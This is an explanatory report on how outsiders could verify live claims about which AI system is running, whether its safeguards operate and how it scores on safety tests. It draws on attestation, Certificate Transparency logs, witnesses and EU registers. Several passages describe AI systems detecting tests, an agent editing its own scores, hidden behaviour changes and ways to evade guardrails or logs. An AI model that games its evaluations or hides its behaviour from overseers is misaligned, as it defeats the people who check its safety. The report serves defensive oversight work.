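# Verifiable live reporting on the status and safety of deployed AI systems

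## What a live status claim has to prove

A live status claim is a dated statement about which AI system is now in service, whether its safeguards are running, or how it scores on a safety test. Operators, the organisations that run these systems, publish a good deal of safety information, but most of it describes a model around the time of its release, and outsiders mostly have to take it on trust. Other fields have ways for outsiders to check comparable statements. Browsers check website certificates against public logs, and cloud customers can check which software a rented machine has loaded. AI systems are harder to check because people also want to know how they behave, and inspecting their files can't settle that.

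Here is an invented line from an operator's status page:

> Assistant A, version 7, harmful-answer rate 2.4%, measured today at 12:00 UTC

The rate is the share of test prompts to which the assistant gave an answer that broke some safety rule.

### How the line could be false

The version named in a status claim could be wrong without anyone lying. A hosted assistant consists of model weights (the numbers that training produces), hidden instructions, filters, settings and serving software, and the operator can change any of these while the public name stays the same. Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang pointed out in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (2026) that today's "Model 4.5" and tomorrow's might be different models. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI withdrew it within four days, and the name never changed, so researchers who had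 tested the model a week earlier could not know whether their findings still held.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested how consistently a model name refers to the same configuration. For two months they sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names from the same account and recorded the configuration identifier OpenAI returned with each of 69,600 replies. The name "gpt-4.1" produced 223 different identifiers. The identifiers also kept changing for dated snapshots, which researchers commonly treat as frozen. The most stable of the six names, a snapshot from May 2024, produced 37. OpenAI does not document exactly what a new identifier means, so many of the changes may involve hardware or serving software without affecting the answers, but outsiders cannot tell which ones.

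A reported harmful-answer rate of 2.4% could be invented, or it could be an honest result from very few tests. If testers gave the assistant 1,000 prompts and got 24 harmful answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.6% to 3.5%. One harmful answer in 42 also gives 2.4%, but with much more uncertainty.

"Today" is the weakest word in the line because a copy published tomorrow would look just as current. A calendar date would help only if something other than the author's own clock confirmed it. The line also has no author's name, and adding one would not show that the named person wrote it. Even if every word were true, the line could still mislead if the operator had run the test five times that morning and published only the best result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of checking methods, rates self-reported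 evaluations as feasible within a year but as providing very little confidence on their own.

### Why a system card is not a live claim

The main safety document for most new models is the system card, a report of tests that the developer publishes at release. It describes the configuration that the developer tested, which may differ from the one users get. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports disallowed-content tests run on the base model, without the safeguards that surround it in service, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The score for sexual content fell from 0.857 for the previous model to 0.806, but OpenAI applies an extra safeguard in production to keep graphic material from users, so 0.806 is the score of a different configuration from the one in service. The scores for older models come from their latest versions, and OpenAI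 notes that they may differ from the scores it published at launch.

Revising the card does not make it live. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected health-test scores in the card for its GPT-6 Astra model because it had misconfigured the earlier runs, and it listed the correction in a change log. Logging corrections is good practice, but OpenAI both edits the card and keeps the log, so a reader could not notice an edit that the company left out. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* covers a separate web page of OpenAI's safety results. That page has the same limitation, because OpenAI promised to update it periodically, on its own schedule and from its own tests.

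Jake Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, compares current practice with testing a silicon wafer only at the end of the production line. Taylor, who established the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would rather measure at each step, as chip makers do. A live claim extends this idea to a product that its maker keeps changing after delivery.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

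A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 standard. The same file always gives the same number, changing one character gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same number. An operator can therefore publish the hash of version 7's weights while keeping the weights secret, and anyone who later obtains the file can hash it to check that it is the right one.

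A digital signature uses a pair of numbers, a secret key *sk* (also called the signing key) that the signer keeps and a public key *pk* that the signer publishes. A signing program combines the secret key with a message *m* to produce a signature, σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which returns yes or no. If someone changes 2.4% to 1.4% in the signed message, the answer is no. A yes shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true.

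A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. It can also produce an attestation, a hardware-signed statement about the software it has loaded. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The TEE hashes the program as it loads. After the program produces an output, it requests an attestation, and the TEE signs a document containing the program hash and a hash of the input and output together. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the chip maker or the cloud company. The user checks the signature, then compares the program hash with one computed from the published source code, and the other hash with one computed from the conversation on the screen.

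An old attestation would also pass those checks if someone replayed it with the old conversation. *Freshness* is evidence that a statement describes the present. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a design for funding agencies, provides this evidence by having the processor sign the hash of everything loaded together with a timestamp and a nonce, a number used only once. If the person checking picks the nonce at random, nobody can have prepared the attestation beforehand.

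An attestation covers only what it was set up to cover. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service whose model weights are downloaded separately from the attested software. That software contains the hashes of the files it expects, and its loader will not start the model unless they match, so the attestation covers the weights indirectly. Ristea and Mavroudis add that the method does not protect against an operator who controls the whole attestation infrastructure.

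Security engineers call the hash in an attestation a "measurement", and say that a TEE "measures" a program when it hashes it. Safety researchers use the same word for a test result, such as the harmful-answer rate. Clearer names would be "code digest" for the hash that identifies loaded software or weights, and "safety measurement" for the test result. If a status page showed "attested measurement: valid" beside Assistant A, it would mean that the expected files had loaded. A hurried reader would think that somebody had confirmed the 2.4%, but the notice would be just as valid if the assistant gave harmful answers 90% of the time.

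The two can support each other. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the safety test inside a TEE, so that one attestation ties the result to the hashes of the weights and an approved version of the test. A reader would then know which test produced the 2.4%, but not whether that test was good.

### Identity, operation and behaviour

"Assistant A, version 7" is an identity claim, about which system is running. The 2.4% is a behaviour claim, about how the system acts. A line such as "content filter on" would be an operation claim, about which safeguards are working. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists deployment claims that people may want to verify: that the model in service is one that passed an evaluation, that safeguards against certain uses are in place, and that automated oversight is running. The first is an identity claim and the other two are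 operation claims. The list doesn't include a behaviour claim such as a rate of harmful answers, which is to be expected because the proposal is about hardware.

Claims about which model is running have long rested on the operator's word. In April 2024 users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server was loading the same unchanged file, in a comment reposted by the software developer Simon Willison. That may well have been true, but no user could check it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes a November 2026 blog post in which Anthropic wrote that users still could not. The post introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves mathematically that a particular model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable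 inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), checking a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 17 seconds, and the overhead per chip is about 72 times that of ordinary service. With that much overhead, an operator could run spot checks but could hardly prove every reply.

For operation claims, Jin and colleagues built a system that proves a published guardrail (a program that screens an AI agent's requests and answers) ran before a given reply. Running inside the TEE made replies and screening 25% to 38% slower. When they tampered with the guardrail's code, the attestation and the reply, verification caught every attempt. But the content filter in the same experiments recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples, so a user could have valid proof that the filter ran on an unsafe answer and still let it through. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting such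 a proof as proof of safety, and note that a malicious developer can study the open-source guardrail to learn how to get past it.

A case from June 2026 shows how much a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In the system card for Claude Fable, Anthropic disclosed that it would use a classifier to identify people using the model to develop frontier AI, and would then silently give them worse answers. After a public outcry, Anthropic made the intervention visible and passed such requests to another model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues more broadly that an operator could apply similar hidden changes to a small group of users, or to a single person, and that outsiders would struggle to discover them. Neither a code digest of the main weights nor a harmful-answer rate taken from ordinary prompts would reveal such a change.

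Behaviour is also slow to establish, since it takes hundreds or thousands of prompts, whereas each of Jin and colleagues' attestations took about a tenth of a second. This suggests testing behaviour occasionally and, between tests, repeatedly proving that the tested configuration is still running. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants gave this idea considerable attention, because users with proof of the running version could tell whether outside evaluators' results still apply. The digest has to cover the filters and hidden instructions as well as the weights for this to work.

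### Five requirements

Detecting omitted results requires an append-only log, a record that people can add to but cannot change or delete from without detection. Suppose everything else is in order but there is no log. A respected measurer, the named body that runs a test and signs the result, gets 2.4% at noon and 6.1% at three o'clock, and signs both. The operator's page shows only the first, and it passes every check a reader can make. With a log, the second result stays visible, provided that measurers announce each test there before running it. Otherwise, they could leave a result out of the log. The log also helps to date a result, because the result must have existed by the time it was logged. If a random number published that morning determined the choice of prompts, the test must also have been run after the number was published.

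Accountable enrolment is the procedure that admits a system, machine or measurer to the scheme and ties its key to someone answerable. It rules out invented authors, which matters because anyone can generate a key pair and call it an institute. Without enrolment, an anonymous enthusiast could rent a server, test Assistant A from there, discard the embarrassing answers and sign a result of 2.4% as the Lakeside Institute for Model Testing. The log would still contain a validly signed entry with a name attached, based on a test that really did come from outside. If the figure proved wrong, nobody could be held responsible, and the same person could return the next week as a different institute. Enrolment matters for versions too, because unless someone registers in advance which code digests count as "version 7", the operator can decide afterwards.

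Unforgeable signing keys rule out impersonation. But a thief who copies an enrolled measurer's secret key can sign a result of 2.4% for a test that never took place, while the real measurer goes on testing from outside and signing its own results. The log will then preserve the forgery too. An attacker might also forge signatures without stealing a key, by breaking the mathematics behind them. Widely used signature schemes depend on problems that a powerful quantum computer could solve, and Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* says that fake digital credentials would then pass verification.

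Attestation is especially exposed to this because its keys and algorithms sit in hardware. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that such algorithms may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime and that delay could mean costly replacement (The Block, *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, but no immediate threat to the public (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). A standard replacement is available, but its signatures are much longer. Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* gives 64 bytes for an Ed25519 signature and 2,420 bytes for one in ML-DSA-44, its quantum-resistant successor. The ML-DSA-44 signature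 is about thirty times as long as the status line it would protect.

An enrolled laboratory might test the assistant from outside, find a rate of 24%, and report it to the operator, who then enters 2.4% in the log under its own secure key. A reader can prove that the operator published 2.4% but has no way to learn what the laboratory found. The remedy for the altered number is for whoever ran the test to sign the figure under their own name, along with the version, the time and a hash of the prompts and answers, before the operator handles it. A measurer can still lie or make a mistake, but its name will be on the figure in a record that it cannot withdraw.

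A measurer can also sign a false number in good faith. If the test runs on the operator's computers, through an account the operator set up, the operator can send that account's requests to a more cautious configuration than the public gets. An AI agent with access to the folder that holds the scores could edit them. In either case, the log, enrolment, key and signature would all be in order. To rule out such false results, the measurement has to come from outside the measured environment, which consists of the computers, accounts and files that the system under test or its operator can change. The evaluators themselves can work anywhere. Taylor wants evaluation teams inside and alongside the AI companies, but objects to a standards body funded by those companies because it would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured. These two views are consistent if the embedded teams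 keep control of their own instruments.

A system may recognise that it is being tested even when outsiders control the test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut emissions while the tests ran. One reader of Marcus's *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, an essay in favour of testing models before release, commented that AI developers would train their models to do much the same if they knew the test protocol in advance. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore propose that outside testers vary their accounts, locations and patterns of use so that the operator cannot tell them from ordinary users.

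## Certificate Transparency and the append-only record

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that browsers trusted to vouch for websites, and used its systems to issue false certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a web address, such as google.com. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements, and a browser accepts a certificate from any authority on its built-in list. One careless authority can therefore endanger every site, including sites that have never dealt with it.

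### The DigiNotar break-in

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government. The intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the servers that issue certificates on 1 July and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. But it had missed one that covered Google's addresses. For weeks attackers used that certificate to pose as Google to about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. The estimate comes from the 298,140 internet addresses from which browsers had checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid. The public learned of the certificate on 28 August, when somebody posted it online. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticised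 DigiNotar in *Operation Black Tulip* for not reporting the attack at once to its customers or the authorities.

The investigators identified 531 false certificates but never established how many existed, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and they found signs of tampering. Suspicious entries could still be evidence of misuse, but their absence could not rule it out. Every certificate from the affected systems became suspect, and the company went bankrupt. An AI operator that keeps the only log of its own safety results has the same weakness, even if nobody has broken into its systems.

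### Public logs of every certificate

Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google published a remedy, Certificate Transparency, in June 2013 as RFC 6962, a technical document of the Internet Engineering Task Force. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to public, append-only logs run by several organisations. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the certificate, and the authority normally includes these promises in the certificate. Browsers refuse certificates that lack them. Website owners, or services working for them, check the logs for certificates they never ordered.

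If browsers had required certificates to be logged, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to either leave the false Google certificate out of the logs, so that browsers refused it, or enter it where Google could see it. The logs make it hard to use a false certificate secretly for long, though they don't stop anyone from issuing one.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, revised the design in December 2021 and noted that the mechanism could log any kind of data. Google Chrome has not adopted the revision. Its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* accepts logs that follow either the 2013 document or a newer format that Chrome began accepting in 2025. All three designs use the same kind of hash tree.

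### A tree with eight entries

Suppose a log holds eight signed safety results for AI systems, *d0* to *d7*, and *d5* is the line giving Assistant A a harmful-answer rate of 2.4%. The log's software hashes each entry to get a leaf hash. It then joins the leaf hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end:

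```
h5  = H(0 ‖ d5)            a leaf
h45 = H(1 ‖ h4 ‖ h5)       a pair

                  root
              /          \
         h0123            h4567
         /    \           /    \
      h01     h23      h45     h67
      / \     / \      / \     / \
    h0  h1  h2  h3   h4  h5  h6  h7
```

This structure is a Merkle tree. The leading 0 or 1 distinguishes leaves from pairs, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. Changing one character of *d5* would change h5, and with it h45, h4567 and the root. The log operator periodically signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed summary is called a checkpoint, or a "signed tree head" in RFC 9162.

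A reader who has the 2.4% line and the checkpoint can confirm that the line is in the log without downloading the other seven entries. The log supplies three hashes, h4, h67 and h0123, which make up the inclusion proof. The reader then does the following:

1. Hash *d5* to get h5.
2. Hash h4 and h5 together to get h45.
3. Hash h45 and h67 together to get h4567.
4. Hash h0123 and h4567 together, and compare the result with the root in the checkpoint.

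If the two match, *d5* is in the tree. To fake a match, someone would have to find different data with the same hash.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose a reader saved the root, h0123, when the log had four entries. Once the log has eight, it supplies h4567, and the reader hashes the two together and checks that the result matches the new root. If anyone had altered, removed or reordered any of the first four entries, the result would differ. The proof is longer when the old size is not a power of two. A proof from six entries to eight needs h0123, h45 and h67, because the first two give the old root and all three give the new one.

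Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. Since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion, a proof for a log of a billion entries needs at most 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash.

The software that checks the proofs can still be wrong. *The Agent Record* (1F916 Maintainer, 2026) applies the same tree to the histories of AI agents and reports that a self-audit found a flaw in the project's own verifier. In a log of more than 2^32 entries, a 32-bit arithmetic error let an attacker forge both kinds of proof.

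### The merge delay

The 2013 design allows a log to return its signed promise immediately and add the entry to the tree later. The longest permitted wait, called the maximum merge delay, is conventionally 24 hours (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). A log may also provide a checkpoint as old as that delay, so Laurie and colleagues calculate that a false certificate can be in use for up to twice the delay, or 48 hours, before anyone can find it in the log.

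A two-day delay matters little for a certificate valid for months but is far too long for a live status claim. With a merge delay of 24 hours, half of the four-day GPT-4o episode could have passed before outsiders saw the first logged result.

Newer logs have mostly removed this problem. In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda suggested a format in which a log holds each submission briefly, adds a batch to the tree, and only then returns the promises. The log also publishes its tree as plain files of 256 items each, which cost much less to serve than a database. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that also runs logs, was paying nearly a million dollars a year in cloud costs for its older ones, and Aas announced that it would shut them down in February 2026. Chrome began taking applications from the new logs in April 2025, with a maximum merge delay of one minute. DeBlasio explained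 in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (2025) that Chrome expects entries to be retrievable almost in real time. By November, three organisations were running accepted logs of this type, and Chrome was ready to stop requiring a promise from at least one older log (DeBlasio, *Discussion*, 2025).

If the same doubling applies, a one-minute delay means a wait of at most two minutes. A safety test with a thousand prompts may well take longer, so logging need not be the slowest step.

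Even in a quick log, an entry can be out of date. If Assistant A scores 2.4% at noon and 6.1% at three o'clock, the noon result still has a valid inclusion proof at four. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes this limit in a service he built for looking up encryption keys, where a proof shows that a key is in the log but not that it is the person's newest. To find the latest result, a reader has to go through every later entry. A reader who relied on a search service instead would not notice if it left out the 6.1%. Valsorda and others are working on an index whose answers readers can check, and he expected it to be ready for production use before the end of 2026. Until then, software could download the entire log of AI results, which would be tiny compared with the web's certificate logs, where half a year of certificates takes up 7 to 10 terabytes.

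Readers also need to distinguish a log with no new entries from one that has stopped updating. RFC 9162 requires a log that has received no submissions during a merge-delay period to sign the old root again with a new timestamp. Valsorda's first version didn't check the age of checkpoints, so a dishonest log operator could have hidden new entries by serving an old checkpoint, a flaw that took about 15 lines of code to fix.

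### Monitors and a log that failed

A monitor is a program that downloads every new entry in a log, rebuilds the tree and compares its root with the signed one. It can also search the entries for certificates that its users care about. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how Ayer's monitor, Cert Spotter, detected a fault in the Yeti 2022 log. It raised an alarm at 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021 because the root it had computed from the first 65,569,149 entries did not match the root that the log had signed. Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066 and found that flipping one bit of that entry's correct hash produced the hash in the signed tree. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed the bit before the log operator signed the tree.

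Nobody could repair the log, because the operator could not feasibly invent an entry that matched the wrong hash and could not withdraw a root it had already signed. Browsers stopped relying on Yeti 2022, but no website stopped working, because browsers require promises from at least two logs and only one of those logs has to be in good standing when the browser checks. A log of AI results would need the same redundancy, because otherwise one flipped bit could invalidate every status claim at once.

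Such failures are fairly common. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In one case, an attacker obtained the log's signing key. In six, a log signed a promise to add a certificate but never added it. *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced another retirement after errors from which the log could not recover. Ayer attributes most of the 23 failures to databases and to the practice of returning promises before storing the certificates, and none to dishonest log operators. He recommends that a log store its new checkpoint before returning any promise.

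Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much waiting for storage slows a prototype that logs the decisions of an AI policy filter. When the software waited for the disk to confirm each record, the median time per request rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds, and throughput fell from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. This slowdown is serious for a service that logs every reply, but not for one that logs a few test results a minute.

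Monitors can also catch false dates. In May 2026 Ayer found an entry whose timestamp was earlier than that of the entry before it, by more than the log's permitted delay. The log operator replied that it had never issued a signed promise for the entries. Ayer (2026), in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, argued that the log's signature on the tree was proof enough. If the signed promise were also required, he wrote, a log could backdate entries for a friendly authority and outsiders would probably never obtain the evidence. Another participant agreed that the timestamps were suspicious but doubted that the signature on the tree proved as much about them. The rules of a log for AI results should specify in advance what counts as proof of backdating, because a dishonest operator might want to backdate a test result.

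### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest log operator can pass every check described so far by keeping two trees. Readers see a tree that contains only Assistant A's 2.4%, while monitors see one that also contains the 6.1%. Each tree is internally consistent and append-only. This is called a split view, and it can be detected only if someone compares what the two groups received.

Readers and monitors can compare the checkpoints they have seen by exchanging them, which is called gossip. Two checkpoints with valid signatures from the same log and the same number of entries, but different roots, are proof of cheating. But RFC 9162 does not define how gossip should work, leaving that to research, and says that people must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

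A witness is an independent party that compares a log's checkpoints so that readers don't have to. It stores only the last checkpoint it saw from each log. When a new checkpoint arrives, the witness checks the consistency proof and countersigns only if the new tree extends the old one. This takes very little computing because the witness never reads the log's entries. Readers accept only checkpoints with enough countersignatures.

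Enough witnesses must countersign that the groups signing any two trees overlap. Valsorda's service requires two of three witnesses. Any two pairs chosen from three share at least one member, so a split view needs a witness that signs both trees. With three of ten, two separate groups of three could each honestly countersign a different tree. Valsorda notes that monitors would then need countersignatures from at least eight of the ten, because any group of eight must overlap with any group of three.

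The witness they share must also be independent of the log. In Valsorda's demonstration, his company Geomys runs both the log and one of the three witnesses, and the other two belong to a Google team and to Mullvad, a VPN company. If Geomys were dishonest, it could show one tree to Google's witness and another to Mullvad's, then countersign both with its own witness. Each tree would then have two signatures, without either outside witness having done anything wrong. A rule for AI status should therefore not count witnesses that belong to the log operator or to the company whose system is under test.

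A witness's first countersignature for a log is also weaker than later ones. As 1F916 Maintainer explains, a witness that has never seen the log before has no earlier checkpoint to compare with the new one, so its countersignature shows only that the log signed the checkpoint. Someone could recreate this situation by renaming the log or deleting the witness's memory.

Witnesses are still less established than logs. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* lists 15 small dedicated devices, held by trusted custodians and all managed by one Google team. Google also runs witnesses for testing and staging, but Transparency.dev says Google's production witness is still in preparation. The independent network provider in IPng's *Certificate Transparency* is also still preparing its production witness, which has no launch date.

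### Certificates that exist only in a log

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a design, under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, that would build the log into the certificate. Today an authority signs a certificate and sends it to logs that other organisations run. In the new design, the authority records the certificate in its own log, has outside parties check and countersign the tree, and gives the website an inclusion proof with those signatures. This bundle is the certificate, so an unlogged one cannot exist. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) gives size as the main motive. Two log promises and the authority's signature would take 7,260 bytes with the quantum-resistant ML-DSA-44 scheme, and a proof made of hashes is much shorter. Chrome and Cloudflare are testing the design on real traffic,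 with an ordinary certificate backing up each new one. In early 2027 Google intends to invite organisations that already run logs accepted by Chrome to help launch the public version.

A measurer could publish safety results in the same way, so that a valid result consists of a log entry, its inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures. Every valid result would then be in the log.

### Integrity, truth and completeness

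A log with good witnesses gives strong evidence of integrity, meaning that an entry was made by a certain time and has not changed since, but no evidence that the entry is true. As Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* puts it, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." Someone who can recognise a lie has to read the entries soon after they are made.

A domain's owner can recognise a false certificate in a log. Google, for example, knows which certificates it has ordered, so it can identify one that it didn't order. Some other logs have entries that anyone can check. The log for the Go programming language records a hash for each version of each software package, and any reader can verify that no version has two hashes. An AI log could use both methods. Anyone could check that "version 7" of Assistant A never has two code digests, and a laboratory could watch for results attributed to it that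 it never signed.

The 2.4% figure is harder to check. Nobody can tell that a rate is false by reading it, so someone has to repeat the test, and even then the results can vary by chance. If one laboratory counts 24 harmful answers in 1,000 and another counts 35, chance alone could easily explain the difference. A monitor for AI results would need a testing budget, and it would catch large lies much more reliably than small ones.

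Completeness means that everything that should be in the log is there. On the web, it comes mainly from browsers refusing unlogged certificates, because a certificate is useless until someone shows it to a browser. Chrome has since told certificate authorities to log all their certificates by 15 June 2026, and DigiCert announced that it would include even test certificates. But an AI operator doesn't need to show anyone an embarrassing test result like the 6.1%, and gains by leaving it out. Refusing unlogged claims would therefore make operators log their good results but not their bad ones.

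Certificate Transparency offers a partial remedy. An authority can log a *precertificate*, a signed statement that it intends to issue a certificate, and Laurie and colleagues hold it responsible for that statement even if the certificate never follows. If measurers announced each test in the log, with a hash of the prompts, the same rule would hold them responsible for a missing result. Unannounced tests would still go unseen, including any that the AI system's operator runs in private to find out when it will score well. The log operator might also refuse to accept a bad result. The Agent Record addresses this with a signed acknowledgement for each submission, which the sender can publish if the entry never appears. If the log operator refuses to acknowledge the submission, the sender has no such evidence, which is another reason to submit results to several logs.

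### Who could refuse an unlogged AI status?

Web browsers quickly and automatically reject certificates that rely on logs they do not recognise. In December 2025, according to a report on Mozilla Bugzilla, a certificate authority started using a log that older versions of Chrome did not recognise. Within 20 minutes a customer reported a Certificate Transparency error, and within about 70 minutes the authority had stopped using the log, without anyone having to complain to a regulator or prove harm.

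This works because nearly all users reach nearly all websites through browsers from a few makers, which are mostly separate from the sites they check. These makers also police the logs. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes near real-time checks on availability and consistency, and a rotation of Chrome security engineers who respond to incidents within 24 hours.

AI has no obvious counterpart to the web browsers that enforce Certificate Transparency by rejecting unlogged certificates. Most people reach an assistant through its operator's own app or website, so the company under scrutiny controls the software that would have to refuse the connection. Apple's devices do refuse to connect to AI servers whose software is not in a public log, but those servers are also Apple's. A web browser could refuse to open the site of an assistant that has no logged status, but this is far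 from what browsers do now, and it would not cover apps.

Business customers can more easily insist on logged results, because they write the software that sends their requests. A bank could set its software to require a logged result for the current version, less than a day old and with enough countersignatures, before it sends anything to Assistant A. The check adds little overhead, since the proofs are under a kilobyte. Cloud marketplaces and app stores could set a similar condition for everyone they list, and governments could do the same when they buy AI services. Each of these requirements would cover only some of an operator's users, and each would need a plan for log failures, since cutting off a working assistant can also do harm.

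Whoever refuses also needs a list of the systems that should have a status and of the measurers whose signatures count. Certificate logs accept only certificates that lead back to a recognised authority. When a reader asked Ayer about logs open to everyone, he replied that someone could flood them with unlimited certificates. Browser makers maintain the list of recognised authorities for the web, and somebody would have to start one for AI systems.

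## Government registers and the enrolment of AI systems

Governments have started to keep lists of AI systems, though few of these lists work like a browser's list of recognised certificate authorities. When a system is enrolled, the regulator knows whom to contact if something goes wrong. Outsiders may also be able to use the list to check a live status claim, depending on what the entry contains, who checked it, and how soon it is updated when the system changes.

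### The first proposals

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers of the largest models confidentially report each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a government office. It would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, so customers would have a reason to ask for evidence of registration. A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information could lose its registration.

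*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea in more detail. Its register would also hold the results of the developer's own safety tests and a summary of how the developer monitors a model after release. Twice a year, the developer would have to confirm that each entry was still accurate, or update it. Governments would fine developers that did not register a percentage of their turnover, and companies using a frontier model would have to verify that it was registered.

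That duty on customers would work somewhat like a browser's refusal to accept an unlogged certificate, but with the backing of law. The rest of the design suits regulators better than outside readers. Much of the information would stay confidential, and the four-day GPT-4o episode could have begun and ended between two reviews without being recorded in the register.

### The EU database

The European Union's AI Act sets up a mostly public register. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, the consolidated text in force since 27 July 2026, a provider must register itself and any "high-risk" system before putting that system on the market. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment, credit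 scoring, education, biometrics and law enforcement as examples. A provider must register a system that falls in one of these areas even if it concludes that the system is not high-risk.

Public authorities that use a high-risk system must also register that use. A private employer that buys the same hiring tool doesn't have to register, but may do so voluntarily under recital 131 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Assistant A would need an entry if its provider offered it for a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants, but not merely because millions of people talk to it.

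The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists 13 items for a high-risk system. They include the provider's contact details, the system's trade name, its purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, the countries where it is available, and its instructions for use. Another item is whether the system is on the market or in service, no longer so, or recalled. This is a simple live status claim, but it covers only whether the product is on offer. The annex has no item for a safety test result such as the 2.4%.

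A register entry might identify a particular version of a system, such as version 7. Under Annex VIII of the EU AI Act, the provider must give the trade name and any additional "unambiguous reference" that helps to identify and trace the system. A code digest would qualify, though the annex does not require one. Under Recital 131, providers should also register any substantial modification. A new filter or a rewritten hidden instruction may well not count as one, even if it changes the rate of harmful answers.

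Providers write their own entries. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, the Commission runs the database, and each entry must name the people who registered the system and have legal authority to represent the company. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database, providers must prove their identity with documents that vary between member states. To register a system, they also need a declaration of conformity, which is their own statement that the system complies with the Act. Only biometric systems need a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. For most systems, somebody checks the provider's identity, but neither source requires anyone to check the rest of the entry before it appears.

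Providers must keep their entries up to date, but the annex sets no deadline for updates and does not require old versions to remain visible. If a provider changed a status from "in service" to "recalled" and back, a later reader might see only "in service". The public data should be machine-readable, so a university or a newspaper could preserve the history by downloading the register every day and putting a hash of each copy in an append-only log.

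Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Entries there omit the operating logic, the declaration of conformity and the summaries of impact assessments. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, go into national registers. A system's absence from the public database is therefore poor evidence that nobody is using it.

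### The test version in August 2026

A test version of the database is already online. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* describes it as the official database and carries the label "POC", for proof of concept. In late August 2026, the Commission's *High-risk AI systems* had 23 entries, and its *Deployments*, which lists uses by public bodies, had 22. The Commission also listed 18 providers, some of them plainly test accounts.

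Most of the deployments look invented too. One public body is called "Demo Deployer" and another "six-seven". An education product named VisionAI 3000 appears under The Hague's police and a Stockholm border agency. The front page also lists a chatbot as recalled by Germany's federal police. Of the 15 deployments on the first page, 11 have the same date, which suggests that somebody loaded them in a batch.

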